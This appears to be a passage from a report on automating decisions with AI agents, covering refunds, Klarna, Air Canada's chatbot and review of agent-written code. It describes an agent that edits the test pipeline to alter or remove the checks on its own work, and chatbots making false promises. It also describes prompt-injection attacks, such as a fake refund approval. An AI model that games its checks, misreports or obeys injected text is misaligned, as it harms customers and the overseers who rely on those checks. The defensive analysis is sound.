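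An AI agent receives the customer's message, the shop's refund policy, and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. It finds the order, works out that the customer wants money back for one mug, and calls the refund tool with the order number, item, quantity, reason and amount. These are the same fields as on the form, but the model fills them in.

The model can also fill in the fields wrongly. It might refund both mugs, since neither arrived as ordered, or send a blue replacement for the green one. An incomplete web form often fails at once, but a language model that misreads a customer can still produce a request with every field in the right format. Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, quotes Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers. Wehmeyer thinks the finance industry should worry most about agents that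 get something wrong "in a way that looks right".

### What else the form did

A form also limits the inputs a system can receive. Suppose the shop's form allows eight reasons for a return, and the rules also depend on four delivery statuses, three payment methods and whether the return period has ended. That makes 8 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 192 combinations, and a tester can run every one before launch. Prices and dates take more values, but the tester can check both sides of each threshold. The shop then knows how the rules will handle any form they accept, though an old fault elsewhere in the system can still cause a failure, as it did at Knight Capital.

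McDonald's lost some of the protection of standardized inputs when it tested AI order-taking at its drive-throughs, a trial it ended after three years. According to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. A touchscreen can leave out the option to add bacon to ice cream and cap the number of McNuggets.

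Forms also keep instructions out. If a customer types a sentence into the box for the order number, the program finds no matching order and rejects the form. A language model receives the shop's policy, the customer's message and any documents it looks up as one body of text, with nothing that strictly separates instructions from information. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by writing text that the model treats as an instruction.

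In a crude attack, an outsider might add a line to the mug complaint claiming that a manager has approved a $500 refund and that the agent should pay it immediately. In an indirect attack, the outsider hides the instruction in a product review, an invoice or a web page, and the agent reads it while helping someone else.

Databases have a similar weakness, which attackers exploit by typing commands into search boxes. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. No equally strict separation exists for language models, which have to interpret a customer's text to act on it. Developers train models to prioritize the company's instructions, and they filter suspicious messages. These measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

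### Why the error rate is hard to know

The shop can test all 192 combinations on its form, but it can only test a sample of the messages customers might write. If the agent handles n randomly chosen messages without a mistake, the highest error rate p still consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After 3,000 messages with no mistakes, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. With a million conversations a month, that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes.

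The calculation is also valid only if future messages resemble the ones in the test. An attacker's messages don't, because the attacker keeps looking for wording that works. If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success, someone who sends 1,000 variants has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse that wording or share it. The error rate depends partly on who is writing and how hard they try, which the shop can't measure before launch.

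Complaints reveal only some of the agent's errors. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund will probably write again, but one who was refunded $28 for a $14 mug may keep quiet. A shop that judges its agent by complaints would therefore miss many of the refunds the agent wrongly paid.

### Does the agent get it right every time?

Unlike conventional software, a language model may give different answers to the same form even when the records haven't changed, so a single successful test is weak evidence that it will succeed next time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how consistently an agent succeeds at customer service tasks. The agent has to follow the company's policy and use its tools while serving a customer played by another language model. One task might be to move a passenger to an earlier flight.

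The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training more reliable agents, the retail part has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the records. At the end of each conversation, the test checks whether the database is in the correct state.

The measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task k times out of k. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

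pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The test then averages this over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. Its pass^8 is zero, because at least one of the eight runs failed.

In June 2024 the best agents, including one using OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Their pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25% on retail tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each task and its runs were independent, its pass^8 would be about 0.4%. A figure near 25% would mean that the agent handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. A firm could automate the kinds of task the agent handled dependably and leave the rest to people, if it could identify them in advance.

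Those models are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often today's agents fail, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* applies it to τ-bench and to τ-trait, an extension that adds telecoms and telehealth tasks and customers with more varied behaviour. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes another successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when technical support asks them to change a setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because its long conversations show how errors build up over successive turns, and success generally falls as tasks get longer.

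High consistency still leaves many failures at scale. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would have a pass^8 of about 92%, but if it handled a million conversations a month, it would mishandle 10,000 of them.

Consistency also affects how easily a firm finds a mistake. If an agent always mishandles a certain request, one test of that request will reveal the problem. If the agent fails one time in eight, a single test will miss the problem 87.5% of the time, and eight tests will all miss it 34% of the time. However, a consistent mistake affects every customer who makes that request until someone fixes it.

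Simulated customers are a weakness of these tests. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines the gap between simulated and human users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The tasks are also more standardized than real complaints, because the designers wrote each one to have a single correct outcome under the company's policy.

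The test also checks what an agent does more strictly than what it tells the customer. *Lost in Simulation* explains that τ-bench checks replies by searching them for required pieces of information. An agent that supplied all of them but also made a false promise could still pass.

### Klarna, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, announced the first month's results of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. OpenAI repeats the main claims on its website. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* adds that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers resolved their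 problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

All these figures come from Klarna, and none is an error rate. A customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer until she acts on it. Repeat inquiries are closer to outcome feedback, but they also fall when customers give up. The comparison with people may also be uneven, because the third of chats the assistant did not handle probably included many of the harder ones.

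The claim about 700 agents also suggests that many chats were easy. It implies that each agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or roughly 155 per working day. At 11 minutes each, these would take 28 hours, so agents must have handled several chats at once or spent much less than 11 minutes on a typical one. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person. Ivanova reports that he called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support.

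According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, Klarna expected the assistant to add about $40 million to its annual profit. At 2.3 million conversations a month, that is about $1.45 per conversation. If the assistant mishandled 5% of all conversations, and a person would have handled those well, the gain would disappear if the mistakes cost Klarna more than $29 each on average. Losing a regular customer could easily cost that much, but the loss would not appear in the customer service budget.

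In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost-cutting had gone too far and lowered quality because cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the Bloomberg report, describes his plan to recruit remote workers, who would choose when to log in, so that customers could always speak to a human.

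The reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. Klarna had never run customer service without people, and it still had "a few thousand" outsourced human agents. The pilot began with only two recruits, though Klarna hoped that new recruits would eventually replace the outsourced agents. Siemiatkowski expected the company's own workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and a spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still "AI-first".

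Klarna's change let a dissatisfied customer ask for a person after the assistant had answered, but it did not add human review. The customer decides when to involve a person, whereas car lenders' software chooses which applications go to an analyst. Customers often know when an answer doesn't fit their problem, but they are much less likely to notice when a plausible answer misstates the company's policy.

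Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 22% more than Klarna announced in 2024, and had saved the company $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) also quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. Both can be true, because an assistant can take over more routine work while the company regrets neglecting the rest.

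Klarna has continued both to shrink its workforce and to rehire in 2026. In Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to fall below 2,000 by 2030, mostly through people leaving, but he expects jobs that depend on personal relationships, such as dealing with large retailers, to remain. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still counted Klarna among the companies rehiring in November. Klarna's new customer service staff deal with the more complicated cases.

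That month Klarna also announced a separate personal assistant that shops, handles returns and makes bookings for customers. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* explains that the assistant drafts email replies for the customer to approve, so emails still get human review, with the customer as the reviewer. Only a small group of early users has the assistant, so there is little evidence yet of how often they correct it.

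*AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that a chatbot at the Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, can handle about 47% of customer service enquiries. Ingka did not cut the roughly 8,500 jobs affected and retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers. The 47% figure, like Klarna's two-thirds, measures how much work the software takes on, not how much it does correctly. Wehmeyer warns that a company can raise the share of cases it handles automatically while approving bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't.

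Such companies could measure ordinary errors with only about 83 hours of staff time, by spending five minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. This check would probably miss rare, expensive mistakes and successful attacks, but customers and investors would learn more from it than from a count of conversations.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare, and the airline later refused to refund the difference.

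In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 (C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees). The $880 Ivanova cites is the amount Moffatt claimed.

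The damages calculation also contains mistakes. Rivers understated what Moffatt had paid for the two flights by C$10 and overstated the reduced fare for the outward flight by C$10. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88. Conventional software does such sums reliably once someone has entered the amounts into fields.

The Air Canada case is weak evidence about language models. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older type. The ruling is more relevant to who bears the loss. If companies have to pay when customers rely on a chatbot's wrong answers, those losses become part of L in the review rule instead of falling on the customer.

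The airline could have learned of the error on 17 November, when Moffatt applied for the reduced fare six days after the conversation. But it was 8 February before an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it. During the 12 weeks in between, other customers who asked the same question may have received the same answer.

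The airline's refund process followed its policy correctly when it turned Moffatt down. The airline lost money because its chatbot had promised him something else, so controls on payments alone would not have prevented the loss.

### The model reads and fixed rules decide

Many companies handle open inputs by using a language model to turn each message into fields and conventional software to apply the company's rules to them. Wehmeyer's company sells this kind of system, but the reasoning behind dividing the work this way doesn't depend on his word. In his example, an agent extracts information from an insurance claim and matches it with the customer's coverage. The insurer then applies its existing rules, and only unusual claims go to a person, as in older insurance systems. He says banks and insurers often begin with a narrow group of simple cases and add more as the agent proves accurate.

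In the mug example, the model requests a refund, and the software checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the return period is still open and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. If an injected instruction makes the model request $500 for the $28 order, the software refuses. The software can also cap the total refunds paid in a day, which limits the damage if the model repeats a mistake. The rules use only fields, so a tester can again check combinations of field values before launch.

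The rules can't check everything the model puts in the fields. The shop can check the order, price and delivery date against its records, but only the customer's message indicates that one mug was broken and that the customer wants a refund for it. If the model misreads the message and requests a refund for both mugs, the request passes every rule. On a web form, the customer would have chosen the quantity and the reason, and the shop could hold them to those choices, but here the model inferred them and the customer never claimed that the second mug was damaged.

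The agent can fix much of this by showing the customer the completed fields and asking for confirmation before it acts, as agents on τ-bench have to do. An honest customer who wants $14 will notice a refund of $28. This review takes little effort, and the customer knows best what the message meant. Like the form, the review doesn't stop a dishonest customer.

Replies are harder to control, because the model can still make a false promise. A company can restrict the model to approved wording, much as Klarna's assistant recited documents to Orosz, but the model can then help with fewer problems. The model may also decide which cases count as routine. If it mistakes an unusual claim for an ordinary one, the system will process the claim by rule and no person will see it.

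Whether this design counts as full automation by a language model depends on how much the rules leave open. One way to measure that is to hold the customer's records fixed, vary what the model puts in the other fields, and see how much the outcome can change. For the mugs, it can range from nothing to $28. That case is mostly older automation that is better at reading what customers write, so it also works for customers who would never have filled in the form. But if a rule lets the model offer any upset customer up to $200 in goodwill, the model decides nearly everything that matters, and the rule only sets the maximum.

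The table scores small refunds under three designs.

| Condition | Web form and fixed rules | Language model decides alone | Model reads, rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| High volume | Met | Met | Met |
| Small bounded loss | Met | Not met | Partly met |
| Fast outcome feedback | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Standardized inputs | Met | Not met | Partly met |

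When the model decides alone, nothing outside it limits a refund, so the possible loss has no known ceiling. Fixed rules cap the payments but may not cap losses from promises made in the replies, so that design only partly meets the condition.

All three designs meet the volume condition only because refunds are common. A company may receive thousands of refund requests a day but only a handful of messages about a dead relative's account or a payment made in the wrong currency, too few to justify writing and testing rules for them. A language model can read those rare messages as easily as the common ones, but without rules the company has to either let the model decide alone or pass the messages to a person.

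## Software engineering: the field where AI agents come closest

Programmers can check much more of an agent's work than a shop can. A shop can check most of an agent's refund request against its own records, but not whether a mug arrived broken. Programmers can run the new code, compare the results with what they expected, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. If general-purpose agents meet the five conditions in any line of work, it is probably software engineering.

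### How a code change gets accepted

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change and who made it. On GitHub, a website that hosts many repositories, a developer usually proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page that shows which lines the change adds and deletes. Software runs the team's tests on the new code. A colleague may then read it, ask for corrections and approve it. Once somebody merges the pull request, the change becomes part of the shared code, and many teams have software that then releases it to users automatically.

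Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can do everything up to the merge, and sometimes merge the change themselves. The merge is the decision to score, because from then on a mistake affects other people. A silent merge is one where nobody except the author commented on or reviewed the change.

A silent merge may not be a fully automated decision, because the author may be the developer who gave the agent the task and may have read every line first. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and fixed it. Silent merges therefore show how often no second person commented. The share that nobody read must be smaller, but outsiders can't measure it because reading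 code leaves no trace on GitHub.

### Scoring a code change

The table scores two kinds of merge: a small change to an ordinary program with good tests, and a change to the files that set up servers, grant access rights or alter stored data.

| Condition | Small change, good tests | Change to servers, access or data |
|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | Partly met | Partly met |
| High volume | Met | Partly met |
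| Small bounded loss | Partly met | Not met |
| Fast outcome feedback | Partly met | Partly met |
| Standardized inputs | Partly met | Partly met |

Volume is the easiest condition to meet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since early 2024 in open-source AI research repositories alone. Speed matters less because most changes can wait a day, although the delay matters more when an agent finishes several changes in a morning.

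Code has a strict format, and a program that breaks the rules of its language will not run. But the agent works from a request in ordinary prose, such as a customer's complaint, and a valid program can still do the wrong thing.

The team can revert a bad merge to restore the earlier code, which keeps most losses small. Reverting doesn't recall emails that the faulty code sent or bring back records that it deleted, so the maximum loss depends on what the code could access while it was running.

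Tests usually take only minutes, but they count as verification rather than outcome feedback because they run before the change takes effect. In the review rule, they lower p, the error rate among changes that reach the merge, and use very few resources. Outcome feedback comes later, from crashes, users' complaints and reverts. A crash may show up within the hour, but a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and a clumsy design adds a little more work each time somebody has to get around it.

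### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests check only what somebody thought to test. In a pilot study for *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) built a small web service with 29 tests and planted faults in it. One fault made the service reject valid email addresses that contained a plus sign, and every test still passed.

Maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, catch some of what tests miss. The research group METR (2026) measured how much, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Software scores each solution by running tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects judged 296 solutions by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

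METR estimates that maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. This estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the 47 previously merged human solutions that METR showed them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, the test-based scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' scores.

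Some rejected solutions were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem at all. The last two kinds harm users soon after the merge, while untidy code mostly takes up the maintainers' time later. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

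These results probably understate what agents can do now. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after reviewers comment. METR doesn't claim the models were unable to satisfy maintainers, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The 68% figure also weakens the case for human review, because it means the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, or the difficulty of judging an old problem out of context. A reviewer's objection is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a failed test, and some of the effort of review goes into changing code that would have worked.

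### How often nobody else looks

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted silent merges among pull requests that agents opened in June and July 2025 and that projects merged by the end of August. They used two public collections, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, and kept only repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. Silent merges made up 79.3% of the 21,855 agent pull requests in AIDev and 49.0% of the 2,570 in MOSAIC-3M.

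Much of the gap between those figures comes from Codex, which wrote 77% of the AIDev changes and accounted for 90% of the silent merges. These shares imply that about 92% of Codex's changes merged silently, compared with about 35% of the other agents'. The AIDev figure mostly reflects how people used Codex in the months after its release.

Developers might be skipping review because the agent-written changes are their own work. To rule this out, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from outside contributors, who had no permission to change the repository themselves. Reviewers looked at 82.7% of the human-written changes and 63.6% of the agent-written ones, so the share that got no review was about twice as high for agent-written changes (36.4% versus 17.3%). After adjusting for the size of the change, whether it included tests and how popular the project was, agent-written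 changes had 63.7% lower odds of being reviewed. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the difference in the review rate itself is smaller than 63.7%.

The comparison can't show why. Maintainers may have trusted agents too readily, or agents may have sent them simpler changes that needed less attention.

### Why another study found the opposite trend

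Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public repositories for longer and found that human review was recovering. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the share for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headlines. Soualhi and Suleiman's data stop in August 2025, before most of the recovery. Their 49.0% figure for MOSAIC-3M is close to what Agarwal and colleagues found for the same summer.

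The answer also depends on whether a study counts changes or repositories. Agarwal and colleagues plotted both the rate across all changes and the rate in the median repository. Suppose 99 repositories each merge ten agent changes and review them all, while one repository merges 3,000 and reviews none. About three-quarters of the changes would be unreviewed, but the median repository would review everything. A few heavy users can therefore keep the overall share of unreviewed changes high even when most projects review their changes.

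The studies also differ in whom they count as a reviewer. If a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, one researcher may call that a review and another an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. They report that the choice of whether to count that developer as a reviewer is enough on its own to determine whether agent changes get more or less independent review than human ones.

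Newer data fit this explanation. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a website that tracks the use of such agents, found that 44.3% of 230 agent changes merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The changes that only the invoking developer examined and the 14% or so that nobody reviewed add up to roughly half, which is not far from Amplifying's figure.

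| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soualhi and Suleiman | June–August 2025 | Agent changes with no comment or review except the author's | 79.3% and 49.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Agent changes with no human review | Over 50%, falling towards 14% |
| Amplifying | May–June 2026 | Agent changes with no human reviewer except the author | 44.3% |

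On this evidence, fewer agent changes are now merged with no sign that anyone looked at them, but close to half are still merged without a second person reviewing them.

Some projects hold agents to a stricter standard than people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests meant to make programs run faster, using an older edition of AIDev. In five repositories where the agent was nearly always Cognition's Devin, someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent's changes and 53% of the human ones. Almost all approved changes were merged. Maintainers merged 12% of the agent's unapproved changes, while 61% of the unapproved human changes were merged, usually by the person who wrote them. These rates imply that about 19% of the agent's merged changes lacked approval, compared with about 36% of the human ones. An agent working through its own account often needs someone else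 to merge its work, while a trusted employee may not.

Every comparison of this kind also risks counting agents' work as human. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, searched 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 for traces of agents. After removing routine bots, they found them in 12.3% of the changes that appeared to come from people. If other "human" samples contain a similar share, the true gap between agents and people is probably wider than the measured one.

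### Whether reviewers still look hard

A reviewer can approve a pull request with one click. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved 30.7% of agent pull requests in January 2025 and 41.7% in July. Meanwhile, their approval rate for human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. The title suggests habituation as the cause, but agents also improved in those months, and reviewers should approve more code when it gets better. Approval rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

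*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, and that the rate for human-written code fell close to the rate for AI-written code. AI-written changes were also usually less likely to get a formal review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The study pooled all the changes, so the busiest repositories count most in that figure.

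Both studies suggest that d in the review rule, the share of errors a reviewer catches, may be falling. The cost of a review, c, may be rising. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

### What happened to the code after merging

If missing reviews let more mistakes through, agent-written code should need reverting more often than code written by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked each merged change from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days. Changes written by people had a revert rate of 11.5%.

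| Who wrote the change | Merged changes | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Agents as a group were also less likely to add code with a visible security weakness, such as a password written into the program (2.9% of changes, against 4.6% for people). A text search can find these patterns, and Kraishan doesn't claim that each one is exploitable.

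Codex's changes got the least review and had the fewest reverts. Its users may have given it easier jobs. Projects where nobody reads a change before the merge may also be ones where nobody reads it afterwards, so a fault would stay in place and never count as a revert. Kraishan looked for later edits to the file that changed most and checked whether their descriptions mentioned a revert. This method misses rewrites that aren't described as reverts, and it may count the reversal of some other change to the same file.

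The result is still evidence against the strongest fears. If agents had been filling popular projects with broken code in the first half of 2025, most of them would probably not have matched people's revert rates. But many design faults and security holes take longer than 90 days to be found.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence from inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools.

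The researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter's output rose by 30% and the colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be 20 percentage points. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers don't claim to know the exact size of the effect.

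Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with practice. The firm came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The added pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, so the increase did not come only from cutting work into smaller pieces. By the end, the firm labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

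Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more reviewers approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, AI tools were reviewing a larger share of pull requests than people were.

Neither the revert rate nor the rate of later fixes increased. This is the best evidence so far that a firm can cut back human review without an obvious loss of quality. AI reviewers may have caught the problems people would have caught, or the hurried human reviews may have caught few of the problems that lead to reverts. The result calls for some caution because the share of AI-written code rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the study ended. A constant revert rate on twice the volume also means twice as many reverts.

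The firm had an unlimited budget for AI tools and strongly wanted to use them, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. The gains were concentrated in repositories the firm had created since 2022 and hardly appeared in its oldest code, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

### Changes that a revert can't undo

Some files in a repository control the machines that run the program. Barrak and colleagues point out that a change to one of these files can open a network connection to outsiders, grant somebody access or start an expensive server as soon as software applies it. The possible loss from such a change has no obvious limit.

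Data loss is the plainest example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the live data and the recovery copies. Jarmak argues that keeping the copies where the agent has no access limits the damage it can do, while instructing it to be careful does not. Knight Capital had the same kind of gap, because its position cap was unconnected and could not act when the system failed.

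Soualhi and Suleiman found that about 4.5% of merged agent changes altered both the program and the files that test, install or run it. Most of these changes edited the pipeline, the software that runs the tests and installs new versions. An agent that edits the pipeline can alter or remove the check that would have caught its mistake, so passing the checks is weaker evidence than usual that the change works.

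Reviewers did not reliably pay more attention to such changes. Soualhi and Suleiman compared agent changes matched for size, type of project and other features. In AIDev, 43.1% of the changes touching these files merged silently, compared with 47.2% of ordinary changes. In MOSAIC-3M, the share was higher for changes touching these files, 56.2% against 42.5%, but that comparison included only 80 matched pairs. People's changes in MOSAIC-3M merged silently about a fifth of the time whether or not they touched these files.

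The median silent merge took about half an hour. When a maintainer stepped in, the median was about 50 hours in AIDev and 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M. Review didn't cause all of that delay, because harder changes attract more questions, but the difference still gives developers a reason to avoid reviewers.

### Is human code review redundant?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that most changes no longer need human review. He says review serves to find faults, maintain standards, and spread knowledge of the code through the team, and that agents can now do each of these at lower cost. Reviewing takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations and can delay a change for days. He also cites earlier research at Microsoft that found reviewers seldom catch deep logic errors and mostly comment on style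 and maintainability.

His sharpest criticism is of the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. As the agent's output grows, he expects the review queue to grow too, until the reviewer approves whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. Such a review takes time and gives a false sense of safety. The company that He and colleagues studied moved in this direction, as the load per reviewer doubled and more approvals came without comment.

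Human reviewers get tired, but that doesn't show that AI reviewers are good. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent pull requests in AIDev that only people had reviewed with those that only automated tools had reviewed. Projects merged 68.4% of the first group and 45.2% of the second. Among 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after tool-only review, 59 had comments that were mostly noise. This is weaker evidence for human reviewers than it looks, because a pull request that no person has reviewed may go unmerged simply because nobody in the project cares about it, and over a third of the 98 came from a single security scanner. The study also didn't assess whether the rejected code was bad.

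Shared errors are a stronger objection. Monperrus suggests having several agents, perhaps from different developers, agree before a change goes in. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models often make the same mistakes. Their test involved choosing between two answers, so the overlap may differ for code. Monperrus lists correlated failure as an open question. He also accepts that a pull request could contain a prompt injection aimed at an AI reviewer, a danger human reviewers don't face.

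The review rule shows why both sides can be right about different changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $50 in time and delay and catches 30% of errors. If 10% of routine changes have a fault that costs $300 to fix, review saves 0.10 × 0.3 × $300, or $9 per change, and isn't worth doing. Even a reviewer who caught every fault in these changes would save only $30 on each, less than the $50 cost of the review. But if one database change in 1,000 destroys records worth $1 million, review saves $300 per change and is worth doing.

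Firms may also be able to shorten review by asking agents for more informative reports. Schmalbach gave Claude models small coding tasks 64 times, and every result passed tests that the models had not seen. With an ordinary request, the agents listed the files they had changed and why in 7% of their reports, and never mentioned known limitations. When asked for both, they included the list in 93% of reports and limitations in 80%. This used 13% more computing and took 38% longer, or about 13 seconds more per task. The reviewers in this pilot were also AI models, and nobody timed a human reading the reports, so the saving in review time is still a guess.

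Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code that the law regulates. The remaining dispute is therefore over how many changes need approval and who decides which ones do. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend sorting changes by where they fall in the codebase, with strict controls on who may change the files that run the servers and the pipeline. Software can apply this rule without judging the code, much as lenders refer unusual applications to an analyst.

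The part of the system a change affects is an imperfect guide to its risk, however. In Schmalbach's small web service, the code that checked whether a login was genuine sat in the ordinary program. If an agent or a person had deleted that check, all 29 original tests would still have passed. A rule that sent only server and database changes to a human reviewer would have let the deletion through.

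## Freelance projects and research: how agents do on long, open-ended work

Tests can show within minutes whether a program still works after a coding agent changes it, but nobody can write such a test for a logo or an architect's drawing. A project that takes a professional several days also gives an agent many chances to go wrong before anyone sees the result. Freelance projects are a good way to measure how well agents do such work, because clients have already paid for them and a professional's version exists for comparison.

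### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 such projects from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. To choose them, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and kept 43. Most of the projects came from 358 experienced freelancers, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After the researchers removed unsuitable projects, the rest covered 23 categories, including 3D animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis.

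Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The researchers left out work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking, and work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Those projects would have been among the hardest to automate. But they also left out back-end programming, which agents do well, because evaluators could not easily inspect it on a web page. The index could therefore overstate or understate how much remote work agents can do.

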